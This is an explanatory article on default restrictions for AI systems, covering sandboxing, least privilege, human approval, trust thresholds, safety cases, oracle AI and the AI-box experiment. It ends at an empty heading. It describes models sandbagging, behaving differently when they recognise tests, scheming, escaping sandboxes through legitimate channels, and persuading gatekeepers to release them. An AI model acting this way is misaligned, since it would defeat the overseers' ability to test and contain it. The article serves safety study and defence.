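# Restricting AI capability, sandboxing AI systems and limiting their autonomy as default safety measures

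## What is restricted, and what it means to restrict by default

People can make an AI system safer by making it less likely to do harm, or by limiting the harm it can do. Three restrictive measures recur in AI safety. A developer can withhold a dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computers. An operator can run the system in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code inside it can read, change or contact. A user can keep the system's autonomy low, so that it does little without a person's consent. Making these measures the default means applying them unless someone shows that lifting them is safe. The ideas come partly from computer security research of the 1970s and partly from later philosophical work on machines more intelligent than people.

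### Capability, propensity, access and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do if it tries, as measured on tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) ties the term to performance "in specific conditions". The conditions matter because the same model scores higher with better tools, and a system may perform below its real level in a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the ability and the chance. A model that can write malicious software but almost never does has the capability without the propensity. Bengio and colleagues define alignment, the aim of much safety research, as the propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

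Access covers the data, tools, credentials and networks a system can reach. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person deciding or approving. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, groups tool access and the degree of autonomy under "affordances", which describe how people configure and deploy a model. It lists the ability to operate autonomously under capabilities instead. For example, a system may be able to work alone for a day while its operator allows it only ten minutes.

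### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it, the harness, runs it in a loop with tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model's reply either ends the turn with a message to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop can run hundreds of times before the model produces a final message.

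A developer at an online shop might ask such an agent to repair a failing test in the payment software. The model requests a test run, reads the error, finds the relevant file, edits it and runs the test again. The developer's laptop also holds a password to the shop's live customer database. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a similar agent, such a program can run any command its user could. The request itself does not confine the agent to the payment software.

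Because the model only writes requests and the harness carries them out, the shop can restrict the system at several points. It can switch to a model that is weaker or lacks some dangerous skill, have a person review requests before the harness carries them out, or run commands in a sandbox.

### Chance of harm and reachable damage

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For an agent, the simplest version is a product:

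expected harm = p × D

Here p is the chance that the system takes a harmful action during a task, and D is the damage that action can do. If D is the worst case, meaning the most harm the system could do with its access, then the product is a ceiling on expected harm rather than an estimate of it. Engineers call this worst case the blast radius; a plainer name is reachable damage.

To see how the measures act on the two factors, suppose that the shop's agent issues a destructive command in one task out of 10,000, and that the worst such command wipes the customer database, at a cost of $1 million.

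| Setting | p per task | D | p × D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $100 |
| Sandbox that holds only the project folder | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | $0.20 |
| Approval, by a reviewer who stops nine harmful commands in ten | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000,000 | $10 |
| Weaker model that errs three times as often | 3 in 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $300 |

The sandbox lowers D and approval lowers p. A weaker model can change both, but the formula can't be used to predict in which direction. It may lack the skill to cause some kinds of damage, which lowers D, and may also make more mistakes, which raises p. The table is based on the assumption that wiping the database takes no skill.

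The chance of at least one destructive command also grows with the number of tasks. If p is 1 in 10,000, that chance over 10,000 tasks is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. A company that runs agents all day should expect such a failure eventually, and D determines how bad it will be.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from 2026, applies the same split to the company's own agents. By Anthropic's account, training and safeguards have steadily lowered the chance of a failure, while the damage an agent could do keeps growing with its capability and access. A harmful action can start with a user who asks for it, a model that takes it unasked, or an outside attacker who plants instructions in something the agent reads. Limiting access works in all three cases. For example, a password kept out of the sandbox cannot leak from it.

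The two factors are not independent, though. Anthropic points out that a tight boundary lets users relax their oversight, and many users want one for that reason. In the formula's terms, they accept a higher p in exchange for a lower D.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

In *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about AI far more able than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives the main forms of capability control. Boxing minimises contact between the system and the outside world. Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. Stunting limits its faculties or its information, and tripwires are tests that trigger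 a shutdown if the system crosses a boundary. According to the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method*, motivation selection includes direct specification (writing out goals or rules), domesticity (goals of modest scope), indirect normativity (a procedure for working out what to value) and augmentation (enhancing a mind whose motives are already acceptable).

Sandboxing is what Bostrom calls boxing, and removing a dangerous skill is what he calls stunting. Human approval has no exact counterpart on his list, but it also restricts what the system can do alone. Refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, usually leaves the ability in the model and changes only the tendency to use it, so it is easy to mistake for a limit on capability. Anthropic likewise concludes that its own training and filters shape what an agent tends to do, not what it could do.

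People disagree about how far capability control can go. A boxed system needs some contact with the world to be useful, and it is hard to stunt a system enough to make it safe without making it useless. *Superintelligence 13* adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only help temporarily, since someone less careful can build an unconstrained system that overtakes the controlled one. It also offers the counterargument that a controlled system might be almost as useful as a trustworthy one, or might help people reach a more stable situation.

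Joe Carlsmith's essay *Option control* restates the distinction in terms of the options open to a system. If people could deny an AI every option for taking over, its motives would no longer affect the risk of takeover, although people would still have to get useful work out of it. Carlsmith notes that much of the alignment debate assumes nobody can control a superintelligent system in this way. The strongest version of this assumption is that only another superintelligent agent could stop such a system.

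### Confinement, least privilege and fail-safe defaults

The practical tools for restricting today's agents are older than this debate. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to prevent it from passing the data to the program's owner. Blocking unauthorised access is not enough, because the program can leak the data in other ways. It may write to storage that an outsider reads later. It may hide a few bits of information in a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services. Or it may use what Lampson called a covert channel, which was never meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the machine.

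Lampson proposed confining any untrusted program that a confined program calls. He judged the more obvious solution, total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, "quite impractical". A customer willing to accept some leakage can cap how much information passes through the remaining channels, which takes fewer resources than closing them.

Two of Lampson's remarks apply directly to AI agents. The first is that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not a property of the program, so the same model can be confined on one laptop and unconfined on the next. The second is that a perfectly confined program may still fail to perform as advertised, and Lampson saw no general technical solution to this short of certifying the program itself. Wrong outputs at least give the customer evidence of the problem, whereas a leak usually leaves none.

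Two years later came Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), with eight design principles for secure systems. One is least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as a limit on the damage from accident or error, which makes it an early argument about D. In the shop, the agent would get the payment code and a test database, and no password to the live one. Their glossary also has a forerunner of human approval, the "prescript", a rule that a person must follow before access and that creates an occasion for human judgment. (Their word "capability", confusingly, means an unforgeable ticket that grants access. Security engineers still use it in that sense.)

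Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, gave later writers the idea of starting from restriction. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965, state it as a rule to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". By default no one has access, and the designer specifies the conditions for granting it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, which never admits outsiders and which insiders may use only in an emergency.

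Their argument for the principle is based on how people make mistakes. Designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and those objects are safer if access is denied by default. A mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to refuse access, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let them in, which can go unnoticed for a long time. The argument assumes that refusing access is safe, which is usually but not always true. An agent that loses its permissions halfway through moving a database may leave the data in a worse condition than before.

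### The same coding agent in four settings

With full access, the shop depends on the model being unlikely to choose harmful actions and on repairing any damage afterwards. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a developer can undo the edits. Anthropic warns that this does not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. The $1 million loss in the example would occur on one of these remote systems.

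If a sandbox holds only the project folder and has no network connection, the agent inside it cannot reach the customer database or its password. The agent can still write faulty payment code, which causes harm when the developer puts it into service. This is Lampson's case of a program that does not perform as advertised, and a stronger sandbox would not prevent it. The sandbox may also cover less than the user supposes. Bolin notes that in Codex it covers the built-in command tool, while tools that users add must enforce their own limits.

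Any approved connection to the outside is also a legitimate channel of the kind Lampson described. Anthropic learned from an outside report that files could leave the sandbox of its product Claude Cowork through Anthropic's own online service, which the product needs to work. The egress control, which limits the outside addresses the sandbox may contact, had checked only the destination. Anthropic has since changed it to allow only requests that belong to the user's own session.

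Requiring approval for each action prevents the deletion of the database only if the developer reads the command and understands it. It doesn't limit the damage an approved action can do. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them, which engineers call approval fatigue. The 93% alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of a coding agent's requests are harmless. But a user in the habit of approving requests is likely to approve the rare bad one too.

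Finally, the shop could keep full access and switch to a weaker model. This may rule out harms that take skill, such as finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in the shop's network, but not the deletion, which takes one short command. According to Anthropic's engineers, a weaker model more often misunderstands its situation and blunders in plain ways. A stronger one, they write, slips up less but is better at finding routes to a goal that nobody expected, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. This is one company's experience with its own products, not a controlled comparison, but it is enough to leave open how a weaker model would affect p.

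### A default assigns the burden of proof

Any of these settings could be the default, and the choice determines who has to justify a change. If access to the live database is restricted by default, a developer who wants the agent to have it must show why it should, whereas if access is allowed by default, a colleague who wants to remove it must show that it is dangerous. The two defaults tend to lead to the same decision when there is plenty of evidence, but to different decisions when there is little, because the person who has to make the case then loses.

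Evidence about new AI systems is often thin. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. Signatories to the European Commission's chapter therefore recognise the precautionary principle for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed with the available data. Under the chapter, measures should also stay proportionate to the risk, so precaution does not always mean the tightest restriction.

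A default restriction can be lifted in particular cases. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) describes how Apple's sandbox blocks ordinary applications from the camera, the microphone and the user's location, but the policy for an application can change once it asks for permission and the user agrees. The default itself can also change over time. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed a file or ran a command. By November 2026, it usually started in a mode where a classifier, an automatic filter, reviewed most actions and blocked the risky ones without asking the user.

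Default restriction also needs a standard of proof and someone to judge whether it has been met. The proof can take the form of a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. A safety case for the shop's agent in a test folder would not cover the same agent with the live database. The restriction has little effect if a single click from a tired user is enough to lift it, but it becomes a ban if the judge demands certainty, because nobody can prove that a system will never do harm.

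## The arguments for making restriction the starting point

Proponents of default restrictions argue that whoever wants to loosen one should bear the burden of proof, because people use AI systems whose aims they cannot check and whose rarest failures they have not yet seen. These arguments do not depend on AI systems being malicious.

### Limits that hold whatever the system wants

Nobody can yet reliably tell from the outside what an AI system is aiming at. A limit on access holds whatever those aims are, since an agent cannot use a database without the password. If people can check the limit but not the aims, they should rely on the limit first.

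*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that permission controls, unlike alignment, "do not depend on the system's internal state". The paper adds that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn to appear aligned, much as a clever criminal can pass a psychological evaluation. Aguirre (2025) makes a similar comparison in *Keep the Future Human*, using an employee who follows every order but has no real commitment to the organisation's mission.

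However, a boundary works regardless of the system's aims only while the system lacks the skill to get around it. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) account for this when they describe how a developer could argue that control measures are enough. The developer assumes that some models and users are pursuing their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, and testers then try to show that every such strategy fails. The developer no longer needs to know the system's aims but still needs to know its capabilities. Clymer and colleagues doubt that testers could foresee the evasion plans of a system whose work is beyond human ability. Using a second AI model to monitor the first can also bring back the need for trust, because someone has to show that the monitor is reliable.

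The argument also does not support restricting every system equally. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* points out that societies match their defences to the potential for destruction. For example, they punish theft after it happens but require drivers to get a licence beforehand. By the same reasoning, an agent that can only reorder a shopping list needs little or no proof of safety in advance.

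### The trust threshold

Trusting an unsafe AI agent can do more harm than distrusting a safe one. An online shop that distrusts a safe agent loses at most the benefit of letting it work alone, but if the shop trusts an unsafe agent, it can lose everything the agent can reach.

Let B be the extra benefit, per task, of letting the agent work alone instead of under restriction. D is again the reachable damage, and p is now the chance per task of a failure that does all of it. Compared with the restricted version, autonomy then gains B − pD on average. It pays only if

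p × D < B, which means p < B / D

The trust threshold is B / D, the value of autonomy per task divided by the damage the system could do. If autonomy is worth $100 a task and the system could do $1 million of damage, the probability p of that damage must be below 1 in 10,000. If a sandbox caps the damage at $10,000, p only needs to be below 1 in 100.

The shop could try to establish p by testing. If the trials are independent and the agent fails at rate p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the shop needs a clean run so long that an agent failing at rate p would complete it at most 5% of the time:

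(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the shop needs roughly 3/p clean trials.

| Reachable damage | Trust threshold | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 300 days |
| $10,000 | 1 in 100 | about 300 | 3 days |

Putting the threshold into 3/p gives 3D/B, so the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the reachable damage. This is a good reason to start with narrow access, because the shop can justify trusting the agent with small things after three days, but with the live database only after most of a year. A single failure would raise the requirement for the database to about 47,000 trials.

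The same arithmetic shows how much a strict default can cost. Suppose the shop runs its trials on real work and has a person check every step, which cancels the $100 benefit of each task. Over 30,000 tasks, it gives up $3 million to guard against a $1 million loss. The ratio is the same for other values of D and B, because giving up B on each of 3D/B tasks always costs 3D. A shop that could absorb the damage, and would withdraw the agent after one failure, might reasonably skip the proof unless it had reason to expect an early failure. Insisting on 95% confidence makes more sense if trials are cheap (automated runs on a copy of the system, for example) or if the damage would ruin the shop or fall on other people.

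### Why clean trials can mislead

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for inferring from tests that a system is safe in use. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent real use, and passing must be evidence of a safety property rather than of "having learned to pass". The 3/p rule covers only sample size.

It also assumes that the trials are independent, which fails if the model can tell a test from real use. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, all the clean results have a common cause, and 30,000 of them may be worth little more than one. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and never misbehaves in those. Only one trial in ten is then informative, so the shop needs 300,000 trials instead of 30,000. If all the tests share a feature that lets the model recognise every one, no number of trials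 is enough, because the model will pass them all whatever its failure rate in real use.

Experimental evidence indicates that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour increased when experimenters suppressed models' reasoning about their situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that the opposite can also happen, and a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions there have no consequences.

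Developers can make tests more realistic, which reduces the problem but does not restore independence. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with real ones on three measures of test awareness. All three rates in simulation were within 2.6 times the real ones, much closer than in traditional tests. Test awareness is also hard to measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often a model states that it is in a test, but warns that a model that does not say so may still be aware.

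Two of the problems that Clymer and colleagues describe would remain even if no model could recognise a test. The first is that some inputs that cause disaster are too rare to come up in testing but do come up in use, where there are far more inputs. The second is that attackers may together put more effort into finding such inputs than the testers did. For example, an agent that has handled 30,000 ordinary bug reports may still fail on one written by a thief.

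All of this makes estimates of p less reliable. A cap on D does not depend on how the model behaves in tests, so weak test evidence strengthens the case for limiting access.

### What people can undo

A shop that restricts its AI agent can lift the restriction next week if it proves needless, but it cannot recall customer data that a thief has copied. If the shop also expects to learn more about the agent in the meantime, starting with restriction leaves it more choices later.

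Clymer and colleagues recommend staged deployment for a similar reason. Developers expand a system's use in small steps and watch how often it fails. If failures are scattered, their rate should rise before enough of them coincide to cause a catastrophe. The method works less well for failures that happen together, because copies of a model might all behave well until they have a good opportunity to misbehave, with no gradual rise in failures beforehand.

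Some restrictions cannot be restored once they are lifted. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), other people can keep copies and train them to do new things. The case for caution is stronger there than for a permission that can be revoked.

Delay can also do permanent harm. If a hospital waits two years to adopt a diagnostic system that works, some patients may die who would have lived. The argument from reversibility is therefore strongest where waiting does little harm and acting could do permanent harm. Where both could do permanent harm, people have to compare the two.

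### Showing that a system cannot, or that it will not

Clymer and colleagues illustrate four ways to argue that an AI system is safe with the analogy of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference to a credible adviser). They expect developers to rely on inability first and to move down this list as AI becomes more powerful.

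In an argument from inability, a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, first lists the ways the system, or people using it, could cause a catastrophe if nothing restricted it. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins chosen so that a system unable to do them could not carry out the listed strategies. Finally, it shows that the system fails these tasks even after extra training on human demonstrations. Developers can do most of this with existing methods, whereas Clymer and colleagues think showing that an advanced system is trustworthy will probably take fundamental research advances.

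Even so, it is difficult to prove that a system lacks an ability. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI research, which demonstrates what a system can do, with safety research, which must demonstrate what it "cannot be made to do". One success proves an ability, but a failure may only reflect a poor prompt, weak tools or sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, in which developers show that the system also fails much easier versions of the dangerous task.

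The testers may also miss a route to harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticises an argument that a model could not do harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) because it lacked stealth and awareness of its situation. The argument did not first establish that every route to harm needs those abilities. The full safety case filled this gap by examining the routes one by one and adding controls.

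The argument that a system is unable to cause serious harm becomes harder to make as systems become more useful. Clymer and colleagues rate this argument highly for practicality and for the confidence it can give, but poorly for how far it extends to powerful systems. They expect that a system able to automate half of cognitive work would also have some dangerous abilities, such as copying itself on the internet and earning more than it costs to run. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also predicts that inability will be the main argument only in early safety cases.

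A developer then has to keep the system weak, confine it or argue that it will behave well. In practice, developers mix these arguments. In one risk report, Anthropic assesses its model's alignment and separately argues that the model can't undermine that assessment, partly because its reliability on complex tasks is limited. That reason will become weaker if models become more reliable.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

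Some researchers go further and argue that certain systems should not exist. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, 2025) bases its case on a five-level scale that ranks systems by how much control the model has over the steps a program takes. The online shop examples below are not from the paper.

| Level | What the model determines | Example |
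|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Summarises an error log |
| Router | Which of several set paths to take | Sends a bug report to one of two teams |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Chooses a test and runs it |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | Runs tests and searches until it finds the fault |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes a repair script and runs it |

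Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from industry surveys, product descriptions, case studies and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values such as privacy, efficiency and safety. For each value, they asked how benefits and risks change as an agent's autonomy increases. They concluded that risks to people grow as users hand over control, especially risks to safety, privacy and security. They accept that autonomy can have benefits, such as more help for users and faster work, but they find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and prefer systems that leave people some control.

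"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" cites a 1980 false alarm as an example of what human control can prevent. Computer systems wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and recognised the error. The episode is good evidence for human checks where an error could start a nuclear war. It is weaker evidence about fully autonomous agents, because the danger did not come from a system that wrote its own code.

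The scale also doesn't measure how much damage a system could do. An ordinary coding agent writes and runs new code, so it belongs at the top level even in a sealed sandbox where it can do $2,000 of damage. A system that only chooses inputs for a payment function sits two levels lower, but it could empty the shop's bank account. The scale doesn't account for human approval either. A developer who reads every command before it runs keeps some of the control that the top level assigns entirely to the system.

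Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents inconsistently. Their introduction describes these agents as able to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale leaves those words out. The proposal is close to a demand for sandboxes under the introduction's wording, but under the scale's wording it would rule out the coding agents that many programmers use every day. Mitchell and colleagues reply in part that an agent able to create code can cause breaches its developers did not foresee. That is true, but a sandbox with no network connection also stops unforeseen code from contacting anyone, unless the code escapes the sandbox.

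*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion but defines full autonomy differently. It describes three levels of autonomy. At the first, a system pursues objectives that people set. At the second, it adapts to changes in its surroundings, and at the third, it develops its own objectives. A system is fully autonomous if it is at the third level and has no responsible human oversight. The shop's coding agent is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but it would not be fully autonomous by this definition because the developer sets its objective.

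Adewumi and colleagues give 12 arguments, which include threats to human existence, reward hacking (earning a high score by an unintended route), job losses and blind trust. They reject the idea that the prohibition could expire once the technology improves, because some of the risks have no time limit. They also answer six counterarguments. One is that people slow progress down, and they reply that removing people would leave humans without a meaningful role, which concerns human dignity more than safety. Another is that developers' safety programmes are enough, and they reply that these programmes do not guarantee safety.

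Human oversight does not guarantee safety either, and Adewumi and colleagues leave developers to decide what responsible oversight means in each case. They define full autonomy partly as the absence of such oversight, so few people would disagree with them in principle, and the practical dispute is over how much oversight is enough.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre, a physicist, argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). These can occur separately, as in a chess program that is superhuman but narrow, or a general assistant that depends on constant human direction. A system with high levels of all three could replace people wholesale, and Aguirre argues that nobody could control it once it exceeded human ability. Aguirre also argues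 that people can get most of what they want from "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the properties or has them at levels people can manage, so society should restrict the combination and leave the separate properties mostly unrestricted.

Under the proposed rules, developers of systems that combine all three would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they weren't negligent. Developers of more limited systems would be legally protected from this liability, and regulation would tighten as risk increases. Aguirre would also cap the computing power that AI systems use.

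This approach is more selective than a general default of restriction, and it explains why a powerful but narrow system can be acceptable. But it leaves out some serious harms. A narrow autonomous weapon can kill people, and a general system that only answers questions can help a criminal. Aguirre accepts that tools carry risks but thinks those risks can be governed, like those of other powerful technologies. Autonomy is also the easiest of the three properties to add later, because it takes only a harness, so a rule that applies only to the model would not cover it.

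The proposal depends on how well people can separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz describes a "Goldilocks Zone" of systems capable enough to bring large benefits but not to cause a catastrophe. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an existing example. But Mateusz concedes that useful abilities are hard to separate from dangerous ones in many fields, including self-driving cars, medical research and software that lives depend on. The approach also excludes fields where the risks are large and poorly understood, such as using AI to automate AI safety research.

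### Restraint in building more capable AI

In an essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that people need to be able to slow down. Making each new generation of AI safe takes time, and without enough of it a sufficiently powerful generation could kill or disempower humanity. Carlsmith calls creating this ability "building the brakes" and wants people to have the option whether or not they end up using it. Among uses of AI, Carlsmith most wants to protect automated safety research.

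Carlsmith would make restriction the default within a country. He thinks a company whose work might kill everyone should have to present a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He also thinks it should be illegal for the company to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that the work meets clear standards.

The usual objection to restraint between countries is that none will slow down unless its rivals do. Carlsmith answers with an invented example in which the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have reason to rush if you expect your rival to, but otherwise you have reason to wait, because rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by defecting whatever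 the other does. Carlsmith admits that the example fails if one leader does not believe in the risk, since that leader may rush regardless.

Delay has drawbacks even when everyone cooperates. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a further 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Suppose safe superintelligence would end both. Another year of delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how one weighs people alive today against future generations. Carlsmith thinks the first years of delay would easily meet this threshold, but that decades of delay might not. For the same reason, Carlsmith warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes.

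*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* objects that advocates of slowing down cannot explain why a slower pace would make development more careful. But Carlsmith argues that it would allow more time for safety research at each stage, with AI doing much of the research. This works only if developers use the extra time for safety research, and restraint alone does not make them do so.

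Carlsmith also concedes that restraint could do harm, above all by concentrating power. A national regulator can approve AI systems without owning any, but no neutral body exists to do this between rival powers, so the state or coalition that enforces the limits might also control the most powerful AI. Restraint could also help authoritarian states gain on democracies, either because democracies regulate themselves while those states do not, or because a pause gives those states time to catch up. Badly designed limits could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

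Progress could also build up during a pause and reach society all at once when the pause ends. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. At the recent pace that Carlsmith cites, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years. Carlsmith expects a pause to slow research on algorithms but not stop it. He prefers limits that apply again at each new level of capability over a single long halt.

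## What theory says about the limits of containment

Restricting AI systems by default works only as far as the restrictions hold, and they matter most for the systems best able to get around them. Philosophers and computer scientists worked on this problem long before capable AI agents existed, usually by imagining a system far more intelligent than its operators and asking whether they could contain it. Some of their arguments show real weaknesses in containment, but the best-known mathematical result rules out much less than its title suggests.

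### An oracle that only answers questions

One of the simplest containment proposals is an oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. It controls no machines, bank accounts or internet connection. A doctor might ask it how to treat a disease, read the answer and decide what to do. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed this proposal in *Thinking inside the box* and thought such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be potentially dangerous.

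The danger remains because people act on the answers. If an oracle proposes a drug and a hospital gives it to patients, the oracle has affected those patients through the hospital. Preventing this kind of influence would mean limiting the oracle to answers nobody would act on, which would be worthless.

The size of the channel matters, as it did for Lampson's confined programs. Narrowing it reduces both an oracle's influence over the user and its usefulness. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so twenty answers can pick out one plan from about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). That is a great help to a user with a million candidate plans, but an oracle with aims of its own could use the same 20 answers to steer the user towards whichever plan suited those aims.

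An oracle is safest on questions where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. If the answer is a mathematical proof, a simple program can verify each step, so the oracle can choose only which correct proof to give. Nobody can verify a new drug or an economic policy this way before using it.

Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists further precautions from this literature, such as wiping the system's memory at intervals and placing it in a virtual world where bad intentions might show first. Other designs change how the oracle is rewarded. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads its answer, and an automatic process later compares the hidden answer with what happened. Since an unread answer cannot influence anyone, the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, and it cannot tell in advance which answers they will read.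 In another design, the questioner sits in a sealed room with the computer, and opening the door ends the period in which the system can earn a score. Both designs depend on training producing a system that pursues only this score and no later outcome. The counterfactual oracle also needs questions whose answers people can eventually check without its help.

Some people doubt that a system can answer hard questions without pursuing goals. Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* describes an argument that an oracle is an optimiser with the goal of believing correctly, because it must select a few correct beliefs from many incorrect ones. In that limited sense it is an optimiser, but so is a pocket calculator, which produces the correct sum out of many possible ones. Safety depends on whether the system would change the world to make its answers correct, and the argument does not establish that it would.

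### Games with a person playing the AI

An oracle might persuade someone to release it. In 2002, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this idea with a game, the AI-box experiment. One person plays an AI in a box and the other plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. They talk by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper has not let the AI out by the end, the AI player pays $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

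The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flat refusal, but has to keep talking. The AI player may lie but may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper lets the AI out voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words by accident doesn't count. Neither player may reveal what they said to each other unless both agree. Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after the second game, but reports that he followed the ones for the AI player in both games.

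Yudkowsky won those two games. He later played three more for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two, and then stopped. Justin Corwin ran 26 similar games with no time limit. According to Alignment Forum, both men persuaded gatekeepers many times, but not every time.

These results refute the claim that nobody could ever persuade a determined gatekeeper, but they are poor evidence of how often it would happen. Yudkowsky calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if the games were a random sample, which they were not. Yudkowsky's opponents had approached him, and his policy in 2002 was to play only people who favoured boxing and could not imagine being persuaded. Corwin approached his own subjects, but they were no more representative of trained security staff. One gatekeeper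 who released Yudkowsky had decided beforehand to ignore the money, out of curiosity about the methods, and still supported boxing afterwards.

Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to an argument that would work on a real guard or to one that works only in a game. A gatekeeper might, for example, release the AI to make the public take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky keeps the transcripts secret because he thinks a sceptic who read a winning argument would reply that it would not have worked on him.

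The game also differs from real containment in ways that help each side. The person playing the AI is much less able than the imagined superintelligence and cannot offer a real cure for cancer. But that player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, so the gatekeeper can't catch a false cure by trying it. A real operator could run the test, consult colleagues, require several people to agree, or end the conversation.

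Evidence about persuasion itself is now much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations among 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, who included professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI was also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

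Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a restriction similar to narrowing an AI's communication channel. After coaching, the experts could persuade people as well as an AI limited to human reply speed and message length. The AI's advantage apparently came from supplying more information faster, so an operator can weaken it by slowing the system down and shortening its answers. But the experiments did not test persuading a guard to break a rule, which is much harder than persuading someone to donate to a children's charity.

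### Why no program can recognise every harmful program

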